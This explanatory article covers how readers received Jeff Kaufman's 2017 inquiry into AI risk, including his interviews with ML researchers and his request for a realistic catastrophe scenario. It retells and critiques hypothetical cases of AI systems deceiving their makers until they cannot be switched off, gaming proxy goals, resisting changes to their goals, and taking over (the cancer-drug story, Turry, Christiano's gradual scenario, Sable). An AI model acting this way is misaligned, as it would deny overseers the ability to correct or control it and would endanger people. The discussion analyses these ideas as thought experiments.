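# Reception of Jeff Kaufman's 2017 AI Risk Interviews

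## The 2017 project and where readers answered it

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger in Boston, spent most of July 2017 trying to find out why well-informed people disagreed so sharply about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He read what others recommended, talked to researchers on both sides and posted notes to his blog as he went. Readers, some of them prominent in AI safety, answered in the comments. The dispute concerned superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans across most kinds of thinking. Those who worried about it feared a loss of control, a catastrophe in which an AI system's makers cannot stop it from pursuing goals they did not intend.

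Kaufman belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. He had joined Google to earn money to give away, and donated over half a million dollars in nearly five years there, by his own account in *Leaving Google, Joining Wave* (2017). In January 2017 he left for Wave, which was building a mobile money system, at about half the pay. Wave laid him off on 19 June. The next day, he went through his options, including AI, in *What's Next?* (2017). Many people he respected had come to think AI risk was the best use of the movement's efforts. He was "less convinced", but thought he ought to learn more.

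The EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first on its list of global issues, but Kaufman had many friends in machine learning, and none of them thought the risk was worth working on now. In *Looking into AI Risk*, he called this level of disagreement "very strange, and kind of worrying". His friends' doubts were common in the field. In a survey of AI researchers discussed on the blog Slate Star Codex, 63 percent rated work on the problem as less valuable than work on other problems in AI.

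Kaufman thought he was well placed to look into the question because he was close to both groups and had some technical background and free time. If he stayed doubtful, he might persuade effective altruists to steer fewer people into the field. If he changed his mind, he might persuade some of his ML friends, and perhaps look for a job in AI safety himself.

### A month of reading and talking

The post of 26 June was mostly a reading list. It included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, essays by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and several pieces by the blogger Scott Alexander. Kaufman noticed that the list leaned heavily towards people who wanted AI risk prioritised. The only exception was Maciej Ceglowski, who had written the essay *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. So Kaufman asked readers for any articles in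 which ML experts explained why they did not give the risk high priority, and for suggestions of people to talk to.

On 3 July he announced a larger project in the post *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017). He said he had applied for an EA grant and expected to spend about a month on the work. He had read about two thirds of the suggested pieces, which was nearly all of the reading by word count because *Superintelligence* is very long. He had also talked to one person from each camp.

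Kaufman's opening questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. He asked whether current approaches would get there with fairly straightforward extensions and a lot of scaling. Christiano calls this possibility prosaic AGI, and it would need no new discovery about how intelligence works. Kaufman also wondered whether work on today's systems would teach anything useful if AGI turned out to look quite different, and how much a strong theoretical foundation would add to ordinary engineering knowledge. He suggested that companies might solve the problem anyway, since they want their products to do as they are told, and that ML researchers might start to take the risk seriously as AGI came closer.

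A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he grouped the people he had read and met by what work they thought would help. Some wanted to start with theory, a view popular within EA and associated mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's programme of "highly reliable agent design", also called agent foundations, sought to work out mathematically, before anyone built an AI, how it should reason and make decisions. Others wanted to make existing ML systems safer and more transparent, as in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that framed safety as practical ML research. Kaufman understood most ML researchers to think that AGI was too far off for either kind of work to help, and that the research in Concrete Problems was good ML but had no additional value in protecting against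 superintelligence.

By 18 July he was nearly done. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he wrote that he was probably "hitting diminishing returns" as his third week began. He had applied for the grant when he thought he might spend longer on the project, but withdrew the application after reaching the phone interview stage. He also did not much like the work, which was solitary and required a kind of thinking he enjoyed only in moderation. Two more posts followed in July. In August he announced in *Rejoining Google* (2017) that he was returning to his old employer. The final write-up had still not appeared.

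It came out on 15 September. Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion*, blamed the delay on job applications, house projects and a long wait for one last set of conversation notes. Those notes never appeared. Kaufman had let each interviewee choose to have no write-up, an anonymous one or one under their own name, and they could make that choice at any time, even after he had prepared a draft. In this case, he and the interviewee revised his draft until it accurately reflected the interviewee's views, but the interviewee then decided against publication in any form.

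These terms probably made people more willing to talk, but they also limited what readers could respond to. Kaufman published four conversations on his blog, with Amodei, the professors Michael Littman and Bryce Wiedenbeck, and an unnamed researcher at a major industry lab. The last appeared as *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017). But in September he thanked fifteen people by name for their help, plus several others who had spoken to him anonymously. Readers therefore saw much of what he heard only in his own summaries, which they could not check against the notes.

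### The conversation with Dario Amodei

Amodei was then a research scientist at OpenAI. Kaufman wanted to talk to him because he was an ML researcher who was worried about AI risk, and few of Kaufman's friends fit that description. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), posted on 4 July, is a rough summary, not a transcript.

Amodei said intelligence involves predicting the environment, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals to pursue. Researchers had focused mostly on prediction and action, which made sense because many hard problems have goals that are simple to state, such as winning at Go or recognising handwriting. In other cases, people know a good result when they see one but cannot write it down as a reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's behaviour. At the time, this mostly limited how people could use the technology. Amodei worried that progress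 in prediction and action would get far ahead of progress in specifying goals. Researchers might then have too little experience specifying complex goals to get it right when AGI arrived.

Amodei's group had just published an example of the work he wanted to see more of. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the researchers trained systems on several tasks by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. Asking about everything would have taken far too much human time, so they trained a second model to predict the human judgements, and the system could request feedback only where it was most uncertain. Amodei also wanted more research on transparency (understanding how a system reaches its answers) and on adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make a system fail).

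Amodei insisted that safety research should be worth doing as ML research even for someone with no interest in the long term. Such work gets an empirical feedback loop, which he thought made it more likely to be useful in the end. Kaufman asked why altruists should do this work if its immediate benefits would lead companies to do it anyway. Amodei replied that transparency and safety are difficult areas that bring more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so they tend to get too little investment. He added that the field had many more promising directions than researchers, and that what got explored depended heavily on what those researchers found interesting.

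In his update of 10 July, Kaufman dropped the question about companies' incentives, saying Amodei had convinced him it was the wrong way to think about the issue. He already shared some of Amodei's views, though, and said in a footnote to the conversation that Amodei's emphasis on grounded, testable work matched his own reasons, from 2015, for doubting that mathematical safety research would be productive. Amodei's argument also does not settle how urgent the work is. He said that depended on how long AGI takes to develop. If it takes a long time, research on goals has more time to catch up, but if it comes soon, from extensions of current methods and a lot of scaling, the situation would be much more dangerous.

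### What Kaufman concluded

In September, Kaufman concluded that he was "not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized" and "also not convinced that it shouldn't." He explained that highly qualified researchers held massively different views on how capable ML systems were, how capable they would soon become and how anyone could influence their development. Some of the people he spoke to thought a bad outcome was overwhelmingly likely, and others a good one. Kaufman believed that someone could understand these questions better, but that it would take much deeper knowledge of ML than he had.

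The rest of the write-up is less evenly balanced than that summary. Kaufman thought AGI was still pretty far off, both in time and in the technical work required. He was not optimistic about MIRI's approach, and said he was generally very sceptical of theory as a way to advance engineering. Practical safety research looked better to him, though he leaned towards waiting. Its value depended on how far off AGI was. If only a few breakthroughs remained, learning to control current systems was directly relevant. If many remained, early work might lay foundations for later work, but the same research would also get easier with time, and some of today's effort might turn out not to apply.

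Kaufman still saw value mostly in field building, which means increasing the number and standing of researchers in a subject, regardless of the results they produce. If safety became urgent, it would help to have people already trained in it. He also feared that ML researchers, many of whom disliked what they knew of MIRI, would come to see safety as outside their field. So he favoured slow, steady growth in the number of safety researchers. His view on the timing of the research was closer to that of his ML friends than to that of 80,000 Hours, though he did want some people working on it already.

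### Where the comments went

Each project post on Kaufman's blog ended with links to discussions on Google Plus and Facebook. The blog had no comment box, but it copied public comments from both sites under the post. Since 2014 it had shown only commenters' first names. Kaufman (2014) explained in *Comments Are Now First Names* that people had been surprised to find their Facebook comments in searches for their names, and that others had apparently avoided commenting for this reason. The lack of surnames makes the 2017 discussion harder to follow. For example, the update of 18 July recommends comments by "Jacob", "Paul", "Dario", "Eliezer" and "Jim".

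The discussions have survived unevenly. Google announced that it would delete all Google Plus accounts and pages when it closed the network in April 2019 (Fortune, 2019). Kaufman's blog has since served its Google Plus comments from a frozen backup (Kaufman, *Comments are back!*, 2019). For Facebook, he wrote a program that collected whatever a logged-out visitor could see, and some commenters have asked him not to show their words. When he refreshed the Facebook collection five years later, he went back only as far as June 2019 (*Exporting Facebook Comments, Again*, 2024). The most secure evidence of what readers said in 2017 is therefore the comments that Kaufman quoted, summarised or recommended, and he naturally picked the ones he found useful.

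LessWrong, a forum where people had argued about superintelligence for years, hosted very little of the discussion. On 15 July Wei Dai, a regular contributor, posted a link there to Kaufman's article asking for realistic examples of AI catastrophe. The post, *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)* (2017), has 7 points and one comment, in which Dai points readers to replies that Yudkowsky and Dai wrote elsewhere.

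Some other posts from that week did better. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists a post on Christiano's research agenda from the following day with 22 points and 16 comments. A link to an essay on MIRI's research by Daniel Dewey of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, had 15 points and 5 comments. But a link to a timeline of MIRI's history, posted within an hour of Dai's, drew 9 points and no comments. These figures are from 2026, and old posts still gain votes. One popular post from that week rose from 118 points in GreaterWrong's 2025 listing to 126 a year later. Dai's link did poorly, but not unusually so for a bare link, and readers who wanted to argue with Yudkowsky had good reason to do it where he had replied.

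LessWrong readers did hear about the project through the *Bi-Weekly Rational Feed*, a digest that a user called sapphire posted there regularly. The early July edition recommended the Amodei conversation and mentioned "a large comment section with interesting arguments" under Kaufman's first post. The 24 July edition listed both of his project updates among its highly recommended articles and summarised four more posts from the project. It noted "lots of interesting comments" under the request for examples, including one from Yudkowsky.

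No 2017 thread about the project has been found on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Kaufman's posts link to none, and sapphire, who labelled items from that forum, did not label his that way. Someone may still have started one, but the discussion people noticed at the time was on Google Plus and Facebook.

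## The request for a realistic example of AI catastrophe

Kaufman (2017) wrote *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, the 13 July post that Wei Dai brought to LessWrong, because he had no good example of what he was worried about. People who doubted that superintelligence deserved priority often asked him for one. He said he had never seen an example where he could say "yes, I see how that could happen", and that they all seemed "kind of silly". He copied out five and asked whether anyone had anything better.

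### The five examples

The best-known example came from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Kaufman was "pretty sure" that Bostrom had not meant this to be realistic. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, had described a machine that turns all available resources into computing power to calculate more digits of pi, and gets rid of humans because they might interfere.

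Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in the MIRI paper *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined researchers who ask an ML system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but reject one to fill the world with robotic laboratories that would speed up experiments and badly damage the biosphere. This is barely a disaster story, since the researchers can still reject the bad plan. Taylor and colleagues used it to pose the technical problem of formally defining "without doing anything drastic". They thought that solving it would reduce many of the dangers in Bostrom's book, but that naive attempts at a definition usually go wrong.

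The blogger Tim Urban told by far the longest story. A start-up builds a machine, Turry, to write marketing notes by hand. Its goal is to write as many as it can, as quickly as it can, while getting better at it. The engineers break an industry safety rule and connect Turry to the internet for an hour so that it can learn casual English. A month later, every human on Earth dies within a day. Turry covers the planet with stacks of notes reading "We love our customers" and sends out probes to do the same elsewhere.

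The remaining example, from 80,000 Hours, concerned a cancer drug. It is the most down-to-earth of the five, with an ordinary company using algorithms for an ordinary purpose, so it helps show where a sceptical reader stops being convinced.

### The cancer drug, step by step

Robert Wiblin, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk, offered the story as a "highly simplified example". In the story, a pharmaceutical company uses ML to generate and evaluate new compounds. As the algorithms improve, people become too slow to take part, and their ideas are usually worse than the system's. The company lets the system design and run more and more of the experiments, and few critics would object to the story up to this point.

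Then the company gives the system the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer". Kaufman did not write out the objections to any of his five examples, but the obvious one here is that the company could also tell the system to keep the patients alive. Anyone who orders a cancer drug cares about that, and would hardly forget to mention it to a system with this much freedom.

The system produces a compound that does very well in early tests, and over several years people everywhere start taking it to prevent cancer. The compound also contains a molecular clock, which years later triggers a toxin that kills everyone with a trace of the drug in their body. The system had found that the most effective way to eliminate cancer was for people to die before they were old enough to develop it. It had also predicted that this would work only if the drug was widely used, so it had combined the poison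 with something helpful. A critic would ask why no chemist had worked out what each part of the molecule was for, and why the whole world took the drug before anyone had followed the first users for long.

A critic might then ask why a system that can predict how the world will take up a new medicine can't work out that people don't want to be poisoned. Wiblin answered that it may well know this, but that the knowledge makes no difference to what it does, just as a heat-seeking missile follows hot objects whatever anyone intended. He also argued that people couldn't just turn the system off, because an intelligent system would appear to do what they wanted until it was certain that they couldn't turn it off.

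Wiblin was right that understanding a wish and acting on it are different things, and much of the worry about loss of control depends on that difference. But his answers make the story harder to believe, because the system now has to deceive its makers for years as well as hide a poison from every chemist who looks at it. Readers have to accept a superintelligence after all, so the familiar setting of a drug company no longer helps much.

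Wiblin said that the concern was about similar unintended consequences, which he expected from almost any goal, rather than "about this example specifically". If the company added survival to the instructions, the system might keep people alive at the cost of something else that nobody listed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in mathematical terms, in a passage that Kaufman quoted in September. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may hate the result. In the drug story, the objective covers cancer cases but not length of life. Adding length of life raises *k* by one but still leaves out everything else people care about.

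Kaufman also described a game people play to show the same thing. One player tries to specify a goal to optimise for, and the other describes the unwelcome world that would result from pursuing exactly that goal. The game is a good way to show that short descriptions of what people want are incomplete, but it does not show that anyone would give real power to a system with such a description as its goal.

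In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), the writer Kaj Sotala had already defended similar thought experiments as arguments for lay readers, who may think that programmers can just hard-code a rule that sounds simple in English. He thought AI researchers should mostly know better, because they know that getting AI right is hard, and getting human values right is a special case of that. If so, the stories Kaufman showed his ML friends addressed a mistake they were not making.

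### The replies, and Christiano's slower catastrophe

Kaufman ended with an appeal to people who took the risk seriously. When every example is obviously open to "but why wouldn't you just", he wrote, critics become much less willing to engage. He found it much simpler to illustrate how other existential risks might unfold and how much harm they would do. In his 18 July update, he said he meant nuclear weapons and bioterror, and recommended the comments by "Eliezer", "Jim" and "Paul". On LessWrong, Dai wrote that Yudkowsky's reply "may be of particular interest" and mentioned his own. But neither Kaufman nor Dai described the arguments in these replies, and no repost of them has been found.

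Paul Christiano's thinking is easier to follow because Kaufman quoted one of his comments in the September conclusion, though without saying which discussion it came from. Christiano wrote that many of the tasks people care about are extremely hard to turn into precise objectives, because some are poorly defined by nature and others play out over very long periods. People can instead use a simple proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want, but a sophisticated system can game it. Many of these tasks may therefore not get done well, and humanity could end up in "an increasingly sophisticated and complex world driven by completely alien values".

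This account has no paperclip maximiser, molecular clock or day on which everyone dies, because the trouble comes from many systems doing many jobs, each good at meeting a target that only roughly matches what people wanted. People already use such targets. 80,000 Hours' August 2022 article *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* gives the example of police forces that use the number of crimes reported as a proxy for the number committed. An automated police system required to reduce complaints could do so by suppressing them.

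A critic can still ask why people wouldn't just pick a better measure. In 80,000 Hours' version of Christiano's story, people do at first notice problems, adjust the proxies and restrict the systems. Meanwhile, society gets richer, and companies or states that refuse to automate fall behind. But the systems' actions gradually become harder to understand and more entangled with other automated systems, and the systems learn to prevent people from changing the systems' goals. Humans might survive with no influence over their own future, or the systems might eventually attack them. The possibility of an attack makes this version closer to the older, more dramatic stories than the comment that Kaufman quoted.

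In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained how work done badly could turn into a loss of control. He described a society in which AI systems do almost all the work and have goals significantly at odds with what people want, and compared it to having ten bad employees for every human being. He said people might find social arrangements that kept such systems in check, but his best guess was that the systems would achieve their goals because they would greatly outnumber people.

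This scenario is easier to believe than the cancer drug, but vaguer. A slow decline gives people time to notice and respond, so the scenario requires that they fail to do so for years. Its early stages also look a lot like badly run institutions today, and a sceptic could fairly ask at what point the decline becomes a catastrophe.

80,000 Hours later stopped using the cancer drug example. In a footnote to the July post, Kaufman said he had complained about it to someone called Owen, who later told him that he had talked to the organisation and that it might replace the example. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) introduced a new profile of AI risk, the longest the organisation had published on any problem. An accompanying article on what a catastrophe might look like includes a gradual scenario from Christiano and a sudden one from Bostrom, but not the drug. Apart from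 the conversation Kaufman reported, there is no sign that his post caused the change.

### Whether a risk needs a story

Kaufman's main claim was about persuasion, and it could be true whatever the size of the risk. But if well-informed people keep failing to describe a believable disaster, a sceptic may reasonably wonder whether disaster is possible.

The 2022 article on what a catastrophe might look like opens with a reply to this request. Someone in 1945 who tried to predict exactly how the danger from nuclear weapons would play out would almost certainly have been wrong. They would not have foreseen the fall of the Soviet Union, or a nuclear standoff between India and Pakistan, which did not yet exist as separate countries. Prediction would have been even harder in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard first realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, but it was still right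 to worry. 80,000 Hours added that the problems in any one scenario are necessarily less likely than the overall risk, which includes all the other scenarios. Critics ask for detail, but each detail makes a story less probable and gives them something new to object to. Urban's story about Turry, with its office politics and its hour online, suffers badly from this.

The nuclear comparison is limited, though, because Kaufman was asking how the harm would happen. People in 1945 were unsure about the politics and could not name the future wars, but after Hiroshima they could easily picture a bomb falling on a city.

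The lack of a realistic example seems to count against a risk when every attempt to give one is implausible for the same reason. The stories about paperclips, the digits of pi, the cancer drug and Turry share a weak point, which is that a system with a crude goal becomes powerful enough to defeat everyone and nobody notices in time. If no one can make that believable, that is some evidence against a sudden catastrophe of this kind. It is much weaker evidence against the gradual catastrophe Christiano describes, which could happen without a single crude goal or a surprise attack.

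Kaufman's own conclusion fits this reading. He used Christiano's comment in September to explain the problem, so he had apparently found an example he could work with. But he still wasn't convinced that the risk should have high priority, and he couldn't tell how likely it was or what anyone could usefully do about it.

Others have tried to build a plausible story by answering objections one at a time. Nielsen (2025), a physicist by background, starts *ASI existential risk* with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. A sceptic says that developers will train their systems to refuse. Nielsen answers that these safeguards are cheap to remove, and cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. When the sceptic doubts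 that anyone wants to end the world, Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin gas in the 1990s. He thinks the best objection is that institutions will deal with problems as they arise, as they usually have, but he replies that AI may improve too quickly for them to adapt.

Nielsen believes that many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. In his view, the more basic danger is the power that AI would give people. His scenario is easier to believe than the paperclip scenario, but largely because a human supplies the motive. It is a form of bioterror, which Kaufman could already picture. Kaufman had asked for a believable case of an AI system escaping its makers' control, and this is not one.

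Yudkowsky eventually published a long story of that kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares of MIRI. In it, an AI named Sable takes over the world. 80,000 Hours retold the story but made Sable more like a scaled-up version of current language models, running as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. It did this to show that a risky scenario might not need a major breakthrough in how people build AI.

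The company Mechanize complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book was more an extended metaphor than an argument, and that it offered no theory that data could prove wrong. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commentator who signs as S.K. replied that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor is an "unfortunate quirk" that harms how people see the arguments but not their relevance to reality. This is a fair defence of the metaphors, but it does not answer the complaint about testing, and no story could, however realistic.

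80,000 Hours has since put less weight on stories. Its 2025 profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, sets out the danger as a chain of claims, beginning with the claim that humans will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals. A critic has to say which claim is false and can't just pick at a silly detail. In *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Qureshi (2025) explained that the 2022 profile had made a mostly theoretical case, while the new one drew on recent experiments and observations. She and Fenwick thought this evidence gave the concerns some support but was far from definitive.

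People still ask for a realistic example of AI catastrophe. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay from January 2026, lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with things that have already happened, including takeovers by humans. One grateful reader planned to send it to anyone who asked "but how could an AI actually take over?"

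## Why machine learning researchers were less worried

By Kaufman's account, the two professors among the ML researchers he interviewed thought that AGI was possible and could be a serious problem, but they didn't think anyone could usefully work on it in 2017. A more believable story of disaster would therefore probably not have persuaded the researchers he interviewed. Kaufman spent much of July trying to work out why the professors thought useful work wasn't yet possible, and his explanation changed as he went.

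### Three views and three disputed questions

In his 10 July update, Kaufman sorted people into those who thought it was too early to work on AI risk, those who wanted to make current systems safer and those who wanted a theory first. Most ML researchers thought it was too early, as did a large share of the people who use ML in their jobs. Work on current systems appealed most to AGI researchers. Some of them thought AGI might come soon and resemble those systems, while others thought it was further off but that the lessons would still apply. MIRI and its supporters wanted a theory, which would have to cover, among other things, logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows, such as a distant digit of pi.

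Kaufman thought three questions lay behind most of the disagreement. The first was whether AGI will look like current systems, which seemed to be the main question separating those who wanted to wait from those who wanted to improve current systems. The second was whether researchers can make progress on theory long before applying it, or have to keep testing their ideas in real systems. ML researchers mostly believed in constant testing, and so distrusted MIRI's approach. The third was whether safety requires proof, or whether people could trust a system after observing that it does the sort of thing they want. He thought this was the main reason supporters of theory were sceptical of Concrete Problems.

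A week earlier, Kaufman had started with several questions, including whether the ML community would take the risk seriously as AGI came closer. He dropped that one, writing that people in ML who thought AGI was close generally took the risk seriously already, and that many of them worked on it. He also suspected that effective altruists were more comfortable than others with long shots, and might back work with only about a 15 percent chance of being very valuable. Better forecasts of AI would not remove this difference in attitude to risk.

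### The technical distance hypothesis

The next day, Kaufman proposed a simpler explanation in *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017). He guessed that the largest part of the disagreement within ML might be about how likely AGI was to arrive soon and look a lot like current systems. He used "technical distance" to mean the amount of new research, rather than the number of years, between current systems and AGI. He thought the existing surveys of AI researchers were little help because the questions were about time and people seemed to answer off the cuff.

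Kaufman wrote that if current systems had a 10 percent chance of leading to AGI within ten years, the questions in Concrete Problems would be very important for safety. If the chance was below 1 percent, they would still be interesting and useful for today's technology, but not "altruistically important". He guessed that most of the people he had talked to would agree with both statements, though he hadn't asked any of them. He planned to write back to everyone to ask whether this captured their views, what they thought the chance was, and why.

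The hypothesis was attractive because it would have reduced a quarrel between two camps to a disagreement about one number, but people can agree on that number and still disagree about the value of safety research. Suppose, using invented figures, that two researchers both put the chance at 10 percent. One thinks such a system would have a 20 percent chance of escaping human control, and that safety research done now could remove a tenth of that danger. For this researcher, the work reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. The other thinks the chance of losing control is only 1 percent, and that research done now would remove a hundredth of the danger, because someone else would do most of it in time anyway. For this researcher, the reduction is 1 in 100,000, so their estimates of what the research is worth differ by a factor of 200.

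People who agree that current systems have almost no chance of leading to AGI may still disagree about whether to study them, because some expect the lessons to transfer. The day before, Kaufman had described people with this view.

On 18 July, Kaufman wrote that he had hypothesised "incorrectly". He recommended the comments that Jacob, Paul and Dario had left on the post, but didn't explain their arguments, and no copy of the comments has been found. Paul is Paul Christiano and Dario is Dario Amodei. Jacob is probably Jacob Steinhardt, the only Jacob Kaufman thanked in September. If so, all three had co-written Concrete Problems and would have known the case for that work very well, but they were not the sceptics whose views Kaufman was trying to explain.

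In September, Kaufman still thought the value of practical safety research depended on technical distance. He had given up only the claim that distance was the main difference between the two sides, and his published conversations give some idea of what else divided them.

### The two professors

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, fitted the hypothesis well in most respects. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), which Kaufman posted two days before proposing the hypothesis, Littman expected people to build AGI eventually but thought it was very far off, especially in the amount of conceptual work still to do. He did not think prosaic AGI was possible. He had also become less impressed with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, since he started working in it. When he tried to replicate results, the systems often did much worse unless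 a number of settings were in just the right range.

Littman concluded that nobody could productively work on the risks of AGI because it was still many breakthroughs away. He had only skimmed Concrete Problems, but he thought that getting better at specifying what people care about was "a great research problem", and he was working on it himself. He saw no long-term safety value in this work because nobody yet knew anything about what AGI would look like. So he and Amodei could have agreed on what to study next but disagreed about whether an altruist should fund it.

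Kaufman then tried to find out whether prosaic AGI was the key disagreement. He asked Littman what people should work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering on current technology. This was so far from what Littman believed that he had trouble imagining it. He thought that even then he probably wouldn't count loss of control among the most urgent issues, though he was very unsure. His answer is weak evidence, since people are bad at guessing what they would think if they believed something they find absurd. But it suggests that a higher estimate of the chance of AGI would not by itself have persuaded Littman.

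In a follow-up email, Littman wrote that people who worried about AI risk were extrapolating from a "cartoonish" understanding of intelligence, and assuming that more raw computation would provide much more of whatever makes it powerful. Physicists can extrapolate successfully, he wrote, to work out the structure of distant galaxies or what happens when more energy is concentrated in one place, but he thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity of this kind. This is an objection to expecting superintelligence at all, as well as to expecting it soon.

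Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, had looked at Concrete Problems and the paper on learning from human preferences before talking to Kaufman. In *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017), he called both good ML but thought they were very unlikely to make AGI safer, because the systems that eventually reach AGI will look very different. One reason he gave was that much of the work on learning from humans relied on learning utility functions, formulas that score outcomes by how much someone wants them. He said economists use these functions because the mathematics is manageable, but that they describe human behaviour badly. He expected the research to solve some problems nicely without leading to AGI.

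Kaufman pressed Wiedenbeck on why AGI would be so different, but they "couldn't make progress there". Wiedenbeck believed that nobody yet understood some deep questions about intelligence, and that answering them would lead to very different kinds of ML. He thought deep learning, if it survived, would more likely solve specific problems than be a critical component. Kaufman had no way to test this expert's intuition against the opposite intuition from other experts. Kaufman recommended a comment by Amodei on this post too, but again did not say what was in it.

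At the end of his notes, Kaufman observed that people had very different intuitions about the technical work remaining and about whether today's work would transfer. These questions are separate, because an engineer might expect many breakthroughs that all build on present methods, or only one that makes those methods obsolete.

### The researcher who expected neglected work to catch up

The unnamed researcher at an industry lab was not worried because they believed that hardware and data almost entirely determined the pace of progress, a reason that has little to do with what AGI will look like. Kaufman knew this person as a friend from outside effective altruism, and considered the conversation closer to a sample of researchers as a whole. The researcher thought that if the hardware and data of 2017 had existed in the mid-1950s, the field would have reached roughly the same point within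 ten to twenty years. People knew how to train multi-layer neural networks with backpropagation, a way of working out how to adjust each connection to reduce errors, decades before they had enough computing power to make it useful.

The researcher saw AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in the same way. Go went from "ten years away" to "done" within a couple of years, which many people thought was a sudden leap. The researcher said it probably would have taken nearly ten years on academic budgets, but a company saw promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before.

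If this is right, there is little point in trying to influence where the field goes more than a few years ahead. Faster hardware makes the problems in a neglected area easier, and after a few years others move in and quickly catch up. Someone who works on transparency today, for example, would only be doing what others would soon do with less effort. This challenges what effective altruists call differential technology development, which means speeding up the parts of a technology that make it safer, relative to the other parts.

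Kaufman thought the researcher and Amodei differed mainly over what fraction of the best research directions people pursue. If Amodei was right that the field had too few researchers to explore them all, a neglected direction might stay neglected. The researcher's argument is stronger if people do pursue most good ideas. The time left before AGI also matters, because catching up on a neglected direction takes time. A delay of a few years is harmless if AGI is fifty years away but could be disastrous if it is five years away.

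The AlphaGo example can also support the other side. The researcher said that one company's heavy spending brought a result forward by years. A funder could presumably speed up safety research in a similar way, at least where the necessary hardware already exists.

### MIRI and the seed AI essay

Many of the ML researchers Kaufman talked to did not know that anyone was trying to reduce the risk from superintelligence. Those who did mostly thought of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI, and were generally negative about the theoretical approach. They didn't believe such work could make progress unless it was grounded in real systems. Littman worried that the AI risk community was making mutually consistent deductions that nobody tested in the world. Kaufman summarised the argument as "Since we can't tell if that's progress, it probably isn't." Littman gave MIRI as an example, though he wasn't trying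 to single it out.

A mathematical proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so it would not answer Littman's complaint that nobody could tell whether those assumptions had anything to do with the machines people would build.

In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, posted on 27 July 2017, Kaufman described another researcher whose very low opinion of Yudkowsky extended to everything they associated with him, including effective altruism. This researcher brought up *So you want to be a seed AI programmer*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2003, at age 24, for people who wanted to help build an AI that could improve itself. The researcher said a crank had clearly written it. Kaufman admitted that he had at first taken the essay for a parody of Yudkowsky.

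The passages Kaufman quoted show why. Yudkowsky wanted "True Hackers" and warned of very tight competition for the few jobs open to people who weren't geniuses. He was tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be "negatively useful", but conceded that it need not disqualify a person permanently. He explained that much of the essay was there to scare people away. Kaufman added some equally confident claims about Flare, a programming language for building AI. Its developers expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could, though by the time of the essay the plan was probably to use Java instead.

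Kaufman wrote to Yudkowsky to ask whether he wanted to retract the essay or now saw it as a scientist might see an old paper whose conclusions had not held up well. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper. Kaufman then asked his readers whether the essay should affect how he judged MIRI in 2017. He didn't report their replies, and no copy of them has turned up.

Kaufman considered the essay because he found it much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's more recent work. The researcher had reacted just as badly to a 2007 paper by Yudkowsky, but Kaufman didn't know enough to judge that one. His choice is understandable, but a recruitment essay from 2003 is very weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's later mathematics and better evidence about MIRI's reputation. An ML researcher who came across the essay first, especially one with a doctorate, would have had little reason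 to go on to the technical papers. When Kaufman explained his doubts about MIRI in September, he left the essay out and relied on his own experience of academic computer science papers and on two assessments from the Open Philanthropy Project, the more recent by Daniel Dewey.

### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's work

Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. In his EA Forum post *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he tried to state MIRI's case before judging it. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed versions of the case, but he settled on a simple one, which Kaufman called the best summary he had seen.

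The argument begins with the claim that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems become capable enough. If designers have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to produce a system with catastrophically wrong aims. So designers need to understand deeply what they are doing, starting with such a description. The argument is that basic understanding protects against problems nobody has thought of, so it does not depend on predicting any particular failure.

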